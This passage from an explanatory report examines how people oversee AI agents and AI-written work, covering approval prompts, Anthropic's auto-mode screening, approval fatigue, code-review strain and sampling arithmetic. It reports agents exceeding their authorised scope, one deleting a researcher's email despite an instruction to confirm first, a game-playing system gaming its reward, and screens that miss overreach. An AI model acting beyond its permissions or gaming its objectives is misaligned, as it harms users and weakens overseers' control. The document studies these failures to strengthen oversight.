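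Bronevetsky's notes also describe bad prompts, which set strict boundaries such as a minimum and maximum price, and good ones, which explained the overall goal and how to negotiate. Participants saw examples of both kinds before they wrote, so this looks more like the researchers' advice than a result. It is still a fair warning about the limits in the refund instruction. They rule out the worst letters, but a system given only limits must use its defaults for everything they permit.

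For its January 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each user's prompts and each of Claude's replies. The average estimates for prompts and replies were strongly correlated across 117 countries (r = 0.925) and across US states (r = 0.928). Anthropic takes this to suggest that the way people prompt determines how effective the system can be, but the evidence is weak. A question about tax law calls for a more complex answer than a question about dinner, however well the user words either. The figures also compare places rather than individual conversations, and Claude rated both the prompts and the replies. Sophisticated answers are not necessarily successful, and across countries, more sophisticated prompts went with lower success rates, perhaps because people were attempting harder tasks.

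In the same report, Claude judged 67 percent of tasks in the chat product successful, but only 49 percent of those sent by software through the API. Anthropic suggests that people in a conversation can clarify and correct as they go, whereas each API record contains a single request and a single response. The tasks also differ, so this can't explain the whole gap. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) offers some support from a large collection of ChatGPT conversations. It broadly replicates an earlier finding by Anthropic that skilled users tend to treat the system as a thinking partner instead of handing over the whole task. The complaints office can't go back and forth like this over 1,000 letters, so its standing instructions have to contain much of what a person would otherwise add in the second or third message.

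### Prompts, standing instructions and examples

The overseer can put the same information in a single prompt, in the standing instructions or in an example for the system to imitate.

| Kind of instruction | Effort | Reach | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Minutes, again for every task | One output or conversation | Hardly at all, unless people save it and reuse it |
| Standing instructions | Hours, plus testing and upkeep | Every output, so a mistake spreads just as far | The policy or the model changes; old rules pile up |
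| Examples | The time it takes to find or write good ones | Cases that resemble them, sometimes too loosely | They go on showing the old policy after someone has changed the rule |

A fact about one customer belongs in the prompt. A correction that a clerk has typed three times probably belongs in the standing instructions. Examples are best for things that are easier to show than to describe, such as how to refuse a refund without sounding cold.

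Examples are also the easiest part of the instructions to forget to update. If the firm shortens its refund period from 45 days to 30 and edits only the rule, the lamp example still shows a refund on day 40. The rule and the example then contradict each other, and the overseer can't be sure which the system will follow.

A new model can make instructions less effective even when the policy stays the same. Jahani and colleagues note that prompts that work well with one version may do worse, or fail entirely, with the next. A firm can use their method to separate the effect of a new model from the effect of new instructions. When the vendor replaces the model, the firm can run its old instructions on a fixed set of past complaints, first with the old model and then with the new one, and after that try revised instructions on the same complaints. If it changes both at once, it won't know which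 caused an improvement or a new error.

### Signs of a bad instruction

Repeated corrections of one kind are the clearest sign that the instructions need rewriting. Suppose a clerk who checks the machine's letters catches 12 of the week's 20 errors, and 7 of those 12 are refusals to customers whose goods arrived broken. If she spots these errors about as easily as others, there were probably 11 or 12 in all, of which four or five reached customers. Someone should rewrite the exception for broken goods before asking her to read more carefully. Nobody will notice the pattern unless she records her corrections.

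A system can also satisfy the wording of an instruction and miss its purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall that OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race. People do similar things. A repair shop that pays mechanics per repair gives them a reason to recommend repairs the car doesn't need. In the complaints office, an instruction to "resolve each complaint in one reply" might produce refunds the firm doesn't owe, or letters so discouraging that customers give up. Either would improve the office's figures by reducing the number of second letters.

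A stricter target would make this worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result from contract theory that when one part of a job is easy to measure and another is not, it can be better to weaken or drop the reward for the measurable part. That is why some economists would pay teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding them for test scores. The firm would probably do better to remove the one-reply target, tell the system what a fair settlement is, and check a sample of letters to see whether the settlements are fair.

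Conflicting rules are harder to spot, because each may be sensible by itself. The system can follow both "Apologize in every reply" and "never admit fault" in most letters, but not easily when the firm has sent a customer the wrong medicine. Running the same complaint ten times can reveal such conflicts. Some variation in wording is normal, but if the system apologizes for the mistake in six drafts and avoids mentioning it in four, the instruction doesn't make clear which rule comes first. If the first rule came from customer service and the second from the legal department, someone with authority over both has to choose between them, because the clerk can't resolve the conflict by rewording the instruction.

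## Supervising an agent while it works

An agent that pays refunds and sends letters can do harm before anyone reviews its work, so the overseer may have to step in while it is still running. Good instructions make this less necessary, but an agent may not follow them. In 2026, agents repeatedly exceeded the scope people had given them. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes one that began deleting a safety researcher's email although she had told it to "confirm before acting". The software around the agent can enforce approval prompts, but the overseer has to decide which actions need one.

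### What the overseer can see and stop

Suppose the complaints office turns its drafting system into an agent. For each of the week's 1,000 complaints, the agent reads the complaint, opens the order record, writes a reply and sends it. In 300 cases it also pays a refund. That makes 4,300 actions a week, and the firm could supervise them in four ways.

| Method | What the overseer sees | What she can stop | What tends to get past her |
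|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One action at a time, often as a bare command | That action, before it happens | A bad action among hundreds of good ones; harm that several actions cause together |
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | A wrong approach, before work starts | Departures from the plan; facts that turn up during the run |
| Watching and interrupting | A log of actions as they happen | Whatever the agent hasn't done yet | Fast actions; mistakes that look normal in the log |
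| Screening by a second AI system | Mainly the cases the screen passes to her | Only those cases | Dangerous actions that the screen allows |

If the clerk spends ten seconds on each of the 4,300 actions, approving them takes 12 hours. Most of that time is wasted, because most of the actions, such as opening an order record, are harmless. Even the prompts that matter may not help her much. "Pay $80 to this customer?" doesn't show whether the firm owes the money. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes more generally that the information needed to judge an action may lie elsewhere.

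Many products show even less than the clerk's prompt does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed approval designs and found that most ask about a raw command on a single line, which usually only technical users can judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without any prompt, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do.

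A plan is easier to judge than separate steps because the overseer can read it all at once, but it goes out of date as the agent works. One compromise is to have the agent stop for checks at a few intermediate points. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that this cut task completion time by 13.54 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it to checking only at the end. Catching a mistake early saves people from redoing the work built on it. However, the time saved doesn't show how many dangerous actions people caught, which a firm may care about more.

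Watching a run leaves the agent free to work, but the overseer has to keep up. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes five agents that exchanged 90 messages while answering a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totalled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. If the refund agent pays a second after deciding to, the clerk can see the payment but can't prevent it.

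### What users of Claude Code do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracks how supervision of the company's coding agent changes with experience among people who signed up after mid-September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent never stops for permission, about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9 percent among more experienced people. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, and the median turn is about 45 seconds.

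Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't given up oversight but have switched from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. The interruptions are some evidence for this. But a person who approves every action can redirect the agent by refusing a request, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, interrupting is her only way to stop the agent, and she might do it more often even if she paid less attention overall. Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. By Claude's own classification, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In some others, the user already had what she needed.

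Nobody interrupts in the other 91 percent of turns, either because nothing went wrong or because nobody was looking. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't measure how many turns contained a mistake. Anthropic reports that among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This fits the explanation that less went wrong, although Claude judged which tasks succeeded. Overall, there is better evidence that supervision has changed form than that it has improved. It is also risky to treat auto-approval as a sign of earned trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

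The agent does some of the supervising itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), while 11 percent of stops were to get approval for an action. The study can't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

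For the same study, Anthropic also had Claude rate a separate set of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent, which is an upper bound because Claude's ratings sometimes included a person where there was none. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. The complaints agent does the equivalent in 1,000 of its 4,300 actions, or 23 percent.

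### The test behind a change of default

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code to approve the agent's actions, and made screening by a second AI system the default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no screening. A fast filter checks other actions and passes anything suspicious to a slower model, which reconsiders it. The screen receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't sway it. After it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

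When Anthropic ran an early version of the screen on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of them. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorized, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses the company examined, the screen had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. Vague instructions therefore weaken the screen as well as the agent, because an instruction like "Sort out this complaint" doesn't settle whether the agent may pay a refund.

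The case for the new default rests largely on an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic ran the same commands through the screen.

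| | Screen blocked it | Screen allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6 percent of the commands and the screen caught 89 percent. (Anthropic gives the totals and the figures of 800 and 6, and the other two cells follow by subtraction.) If a person had also checked whatever the screen allowed, the number caught would have risen only from 937 to 943. By the break-even rule, human checking with a catch rate this low is worthwhile only where errors are common or very damaging.

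The experiment also gives the most direct evidence of approval fatigue. People refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, people who reached 50 prompts may have been faster or more careless from the start, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the difference. People refused few dangerous commands even early in a session, so long sessions can't be the whole problem.

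Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run longer. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than an engineer whose database is at risk. The commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas the screen has performed worst on questions of consent.

In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined real work sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. A model rated 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

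Yan found much better human performance in an independent experiment. In it, 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as purchases and emails. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third wrote standing rules for which actions to allow, ask about or forbid. The rule-writers stopped about 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the task. People who approved each action stopped 20.1 percentage points more, and the model stopped 14.5 points more, so people reviewing each action did at least as well as the model.

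Differences in design could explain much of the apparent contradiction between the two experiments. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts rather than dozens, and the prompts described actions in plain language. The participants had just practised on examples, and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal. People who see a bad request every few minutes have a reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers saw only one bad request in a whole session, which is closer to ordinary work with an agent.

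Reducing the number of prompts was not enough in Yan's study, though. The rule-writers saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they let more overreach through. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put most decisions off until later, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

In October Anthropic announced that screening would also become the default in most of its Claude apps, although the data it published in August come only from Claude Code. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

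### Why approval rates prove so little

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and suggests that many users click without reading. The experiment supports that suggestion, but the approval rate doesn't, because attentive and inattentive users can have the same rate. Suppose a user should refuse 30 of 1,000 requests. A perfectly attentive user refuses those 30 and approves the other 97 percent. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97 percent, but stops only about one of the bad ones.

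People's permission settings are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had created standing permissions, most of which were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users reject 39 percent of plans but 3 percent of requests for a single action. They evidently read plans, and a plan is a better place to disagree because it comes early and is easy to change. But users often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have found a danger. Nobody planted dangerous steps in the plans to test whether users would notice them, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often users catch a dangerous plan.

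### The shortcuts people take

Interviews give a better idea of what happens between prompts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits in advance, drafted plans with the agent and reviewed its work afterwards, but they rarely watched it live. Their tasks were small, so the agents finished quickly. Interrupting also worked poorly. One developer preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again, because it didn't get back on track after a correction. This casts doubt on the idea that people who stop approving actions generally start monitoring them, though 17 interviews can't settle the matter, and agents now run for longer.

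To save time afterwards, the developers relied on four assumptions:

- the agent did what its plan said;
- code that passes its tests is correct;
- a quick look will reveal problems;
- in unfamiliar territory, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because nobody can read everything an agent does. Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows how such assumptions fail. (Samir Passi worked on both studies.) The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speeds first and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the range that the automatic check accepted, which hid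 the mistake. Reading a sensible plan would not have exposed it either. The researchers found it only when they traced how the agent had reached its result. With a different fly, the same procedure could have given a wrong answer.

A quick look can fail just as easily. Another task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground at each moment of its walk. One of the programming languages used counts from zero and another from one, so an agent that overlooks the difference shifts every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment.

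The fourth assumption is the hardest to correct, because the person who makes it can't judge the result. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more if the agents agreed. If the agents tend to make the same mistakes, the developer is counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did.

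Quick checks can work when the person knows exactly what to look for. The lead researcher in the fly laboratory plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, there is an error earlier in the analysis. The clerk could watch the share of complaints that end in a refund. If it is usually 30 percent and jumps to 60 percent after someone edits the instructions, she should stop the agent. But she wouldn't see from this share that the agent was giving the usual number of refunds to the wrong customers, just as the researcher can miss the shift of one frame in the leg plot.

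Like Sterz and colleagues, Passi and Singh argue that overseers can't intervene in time unless they know the system's limits, see what it is doing and control what it is allowed to do. Vendors tend to provide ways to intervene and neglect the rest, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

### Sorting actions before the run

Since a supervisor's attention is limited, the firm should decide before the run which actions need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows harmless ones and sends the rest to a person. The complaints office could apply this as follows.

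1. List everything the agent can do, including actions it should never need, such as changing its own permissions.
2. For each action, write down who could undo it, how long that would take and what a mistake would cost the firm and the customer.
3. Make actions easier to undo where possible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests drafts, dry runs and staged execution. Holding each letter for an hour before it goes out gives the clerk time to stop it.
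4. Assign each action a rule, and use "ask" only where a person has the information to decide.

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the complaint and its order record | Nothing to undo | Very low | Allow and log |
| Save a draft | Yes | Very low | Allow |
| Send a routine letter or pay a small refund | During the one-hour hold | Moderate | Screen, hold, then audit a sample |
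| Settle one of the 100 risky complaints | Only with difficulty | High | Clerk approves the whole case |
| Pay more than $300 or change its own permissions | Perhaps not | Very high | Block |

The clerk now approves 100 cases a week instead of 4,300 actions. At six minutes each, that takes 10 hours, slightly less than clicking through everything at ten seconds an action. She sees the complaint, the order record, the refund and the letter together, so she can tell whether the payment is due. The prompt should also state what she can still undo after approving. (An agent that waits for her does nothing in the meantime, which has costs of its own.)

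Actions of the same type can carry very different risks, so the sorting needs some care. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that lets an agent edit files in the user's project freely but always asks before the agent writes elsewhere in the home directory, because changing a settings file there could alter the agent's permissions. Small actions can also add up. Ten refunds of $90 to one customer may each look routine, so the $300 limit should apply to the customer's total as well as to each payment.

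## Reviewing finished work that outruns the reviewers

Sorting an agent's actions in advance spares the overseer most approvals, but someone must still check the finished work, and AI produces a lot of it. Software is a good place to study this because developers' tools record reviews. A developer who wants to change a program opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read and comment on before anyone merges it into the shared code. If a merged change causes problems, the team can revert it, restoring the earlier version.

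### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

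The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. Developers don't seem to have split the same work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI's contribution is harder to determine because developers chose when to start using the tools. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with that person's earlier output and with the output of coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by about 1.5, though two stricter methods suggest smaller effects.

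Human reviewers couldn't keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew 3.1 times in number while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. If these shares describe the same months as the output figures, an average developer's pull requests break down as follows.

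| Pull requests per active developer per month | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.2 | 44.3 | 2.1 |
| At least one person reviewed it | 18.9 | 30.1 | 1.6 |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 8.3 | 9.3 | 1.1 |
| No person reviewed it | 2.3 | 14.2 | 6.1 |

People reviewed about 60 percent more changes per developer than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about sixfold. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The records don't show whether a silent approval followed a careful reading.

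After the mandate, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to a decision than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They drew about 9 percent more human comments but no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues think this points to more engaged reviewers rather than worse code, though the extra time could also come from changes waiting between comments.

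Delays across the company peaked in 2025 and then eased because the company sent fewer changes through review with human comments. Reviewers had not caught up. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took about 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rush.

### What flat revert rates show

Reverts, one sign of bad code getting through, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, even though humans did much less review. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent. He and colleagues describe this as essentially flat, but it means the unmerged share rose from 9 to 15 percent.

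A flat revert rate is good evidence against a surge in changes so broken that teams have to undo them. It is weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes, because developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues therefore also looked for repairs. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) within a week of merging an AI-written change than after merging another change. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that they were simply busier. This test misses repairs by anyone other than the original author, and it doesn't show whether a fix was related to the earlier change.

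The revert rate also doesn't reflect growth in volume. If a company reverts 2 percent of 1,000 changes and later 2 percent of 3,100, the rate is flat, but the company has 62 failures to deal with instead of 20. And a revert requires someone to notice the problem. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never cause a failure that anyone traces back to it.

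A more favourable explanation is that reviewers kept their attention on the changes that needed it and dropped reviews that had rarely prevented anything. This would fit the number of pull requests per developer that drew a written comment, which didn't fall. AI reviewers may also have caught much of what people no longer looked for. The company's records are compatible with both explanations, and with damage that hasn't shown up yet.

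### Thinner review elsewhere

A company with unlimited budgets for AI tools is unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers merged pull requests in more than 2,000 open-source repositories related to AI. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

Human review held up better there. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, roughly the same share as in 2024. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but that gap disappears if each contributor counts equally instead of each pull request. The main exception was 42 accounts that use automation to submit at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30 percent of theirs, compared with about half in 2024. Some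 of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI were probably AI-written too, because traces can be easily removed or never left at all.

By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46 percent of their 2024 level for pull requests without traces of AI and to 36 percent for those with them. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code, or about 2.8 times as much. With 46 percent as many comments per line, that contributor would still receive about 1.3 times as many comments in total. This rough calculation suggests that reviewers were spreading at least as much effort as before over far more code.

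*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests on open-source projects in 2025. They approved 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Their comments per review fell by 22 percent. The approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

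Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. That is weaker evidence than it appears, since reviewers usually have less to say about a change they approve than one they want fixed. Yu and colleagues also did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. All four main agents received updates during the year, so the code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it.

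Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who could compare their current reviewing with the past, 47 percent said they now more often review less thoroughly than they would like, and 19 percent said less often. Authors who couldn't explain their own changes were more common for 49 percent and less common for 26 percent. But 47 percent said that pull request descriptions now lack needed context less often, and 20 percent said more often, so AI has made part of the reviewer's job easier.

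In the survey, 71 percent agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward bigger questions, such as whether a change has a sensible design and solves the right problem. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI had dealt with the small errors. Others had made the shift because they no longer had time to read every line, so nobody may be checking the details.

### Ways of coping with too much work

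The complaints office faces the same shortage if it has only one clerk to check its 1,000 drafts. At six minutes a letter, she can check 400 in a 40-hour week. The 20 serious errors and the 60 percent catch rate stay the same in the table. For the row on AI review, suppose that a second AI system flags 70 percent of the bad letters and 10 percent of the good ones.

| Response | What the clerk does | Errors that reach customers each week | Main drawback |
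|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Checks 400 letters and holds the rest | 3 | The backlog grows by 600 letters a week |
| Read faster | Checks all 1,000 at 2.4 minutes each | 12 if she still catches 40%; 15 if she catches 24% | Nobody knows how far her catch rate falls |
| Sample | Checks 400 at random and sends the rest | 15 | Most errors go out unread |
| Review by risk | Checks the 100 risky letters and 300 others | 12 | Errors in letters that look routine get through |
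| Let AI review first | Checks the 112 letters that the second system flags | 12 | Both systems may miss the same errors |
| Cap output | Checks 400 drafts, the most the system may write | 3 | 600 complaints a week need another answer |

Waiting and capping output look best in the third column only because 600 customers get no letter. For the office they amount to much the same thing, since customers decide how many complaints arrive. A software company has more choice, because nobody has to build every feature that an agent can write. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 18 percent had used or seen a rule that blocks oversized pull requests. (Open-source projects flooded with submissions have taken stronger measures, which come up under choosing.)

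If nobody decides what to do, reviewers read faster. Newman and colleagues found that 42 percent felt pressure to speed up their reviews more often than before, while only 13 percent felt it less often. One interviewee said of authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Reading faster can be the better choice. By the table's figures, a clerk who rushes through everything does better than one who carefully checks a random 400, if she still catches more than 24 percent of the errors. The manager would have to measure her catch rate at the faster pace to know whether she does.

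Meta combines review by risk with AI review in a system called RADAR, which Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe. It works in steps:

1. Rules exclude sensitive changes, such as human-written ones that touch code subject to financial-reporting law, and automated sources with a record of causing incidents.
2. A model estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause harm. For most human-written changes, only the safest 5 percent qualify. For trusted kinds of AI-written change, the safest 50 percent do.
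3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It accepts a change only if it is at least 8 out of 10 confident and finds nothing but safe edits, such as the removal of unused code.
4. Automatic checks run before the system merges the change without a person.

The risk score matters most here. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging 10 percent of changes catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then 13.5 times as likely as an unflagged one to cause an incident. The office's sorting is weaker, since the 100 risky letters are about nine times as likely as the others to be wrong.

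RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Teams reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. These are Meta's own figures. They don't show that RADAR reviews as well as people, because it selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble whoever reviews them. A fair test would randomly assign equally safe changes to RADAR or to a human reviewer.

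Whether AI should review first depends on how many errors it finds. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected bugs that people had found in open-source projects and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. They gave AI reviewers 1,000 of these pull requests without saying they contained bugs. The best system named the known bug among its five most serious comments 71.9 percent of the time, at about $3 a review. A model from February 2026 had scored 47.7 percent, so this ability improved quickly. The best system found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2 percent of those people found only later.

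Yang and colleagues calculate that people and AI together would catch 82.1 percent of the bugs in their test. Human reviewers had caught half of those bugs, so people get 50 percent by definition. The AI catches 64.2 percent of the other half, which adds 32.1 points. The total holds only if people review as well after the AI as they did without it. The test leaves out bugs that nobody ever found.

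The result may also overstate how well AI reviewers do on other work. On a company's private code, performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone. The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on those that mixed several kinds of file. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain. The best system made about six comments per review, and the test doesn't measure how many were false alarms. It also provides little evidence on whether AI reviewers overlook the mistakes that AI writers make, because the pull requests date back as far as 2015 and people must have written many of them.

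AI review doesn't necessarily relieve human reviewers either. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78 percent of those who answered said it improved the quality of their reviewing, and 68 percent said it made them faster. Yet people who used it found it no easier to keep up, and if anything slightly harder, perhaps because those with the longest queues tried it first. Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

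The developers' favourite remedy was to move work back to the author. Asked for the two most helpful organizational measures they had seen, 27 percent named expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them, and 26 percent named better explanations of what a change is for. The survey measured opinions, not bugs caught, and it favoured common measures because people could choose only from those they knew. Still, an author who must explain an AI-written change has a reason to read it. The office could likewise have the drafting system attach the relevant lines of the order record to each letter, which would shorten the clerk's six minutes without asking her to skip anything.

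### How large a sample has to be

An office that can't check every letter can still find out how the system is doing from a random sample. If each letter has a probability *p* of containing an error, the chance that a sample of *n* letters contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Setting this to 95 percent and solving for *n* gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

With an error rate of 2 percent, *n* is 148.3, so the clerk needs 149 letters, or about 15 hours of work. (If exactly 20 of this week's 1,000 letters are wrong, 138 are enough, because each good letter she sets aside makes the rest slightly more likely to be bad.)

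But she may miss an error in the sample. If she catches 60 percent of errors, the chance that she finds one in any given letter is 0.02 × 0.60, or 1.2 percent. She then needs to check 249 letters, which takes about 25 hours, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. If the office ignores her catch rate and stops after 149 letters in which she found no errors, it will conclude with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 2 percent, when the sample only shows that it is below about 3.3 percent.

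As machines make fewer errors, reviewers need larger samples to find one. If the error rate fell to 0.2 percent, even a perfect reader would need 1,497 letters, more than the office sends in a week. Common faults take far fewer checks to find. Bodkin and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a proposal to question AI researchers about work they have signed off. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random checks give a 99 percent chance of finding a failure.

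Sampling measures the process that produces the letters but does little for customers whose letters the clerk doesn't check. A random sample of 249 letters contains about five of the week's 20 errors, and the clerk catches three, so 17 customers still get a bad letter. The office could hold the whole batch until she finishes and read every letter if she finds an error, but at this error rate she would find one almost every week, so sampling would rarely save any work.

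Checking a sample protects more people when the errors have a common cause. If all 20 errors come from one wrong deadline, she can search for that deadline once she finds the first error, and correct the other 19 if the office has held the batch. Finding one of 20 unrelated slips doesn't help her locate the rest. Where even one error is too many, as with another customer's address, software can check every letter instead.

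### Signs that review is failing

Time per item is the easiest measure to monitor. A clerk who needs six minutes to compare a letter with the order record can't do it in two. Software can also log whether she opened the record, which is better evidence than the time she spent. The time between submission and approval is a poor substitute for time per item because it includes waiting. Yu and colleagues' reviewers took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in their earlier reviews and 13.5 hours in their later ones, probably because queues were longer rather than because they read more carefully.

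Approvals in batches are another warning sign. Thirty approvals in the last five minutes of Friday suggest that the reviewer didn't read the work, although they might have read all thirty items during the day and approved them at the end. Yu and colleagues suggest that a second person inspect some of the work when one reviewer approves a long run without objection.

The corrections reviewers make can also suggest whether they are checking the work. If the clerk changes greetings and commas but never a sum or a deadline, she may be reading the letters without checking them. If 2 percent of letters contain a serious error and she catches 60 percent of those, she has less than a 5 percent chance of getting through 249 letters without making a serious correction. If she does, either the drafts have improved or she has stopped finding their mistakes, and the office would have to plant errors to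 learn which.

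## Editing machine drafts

A clerk who finds a wrong sum in a draft letter can reject the letter or correct the sum. Correcting it is usually quicker, but she then has to work within a structure and line of argument she didn't choose. Translators have corrected machine translations in this way for decades, a practice they call post-editing.

### Post-editing in translation

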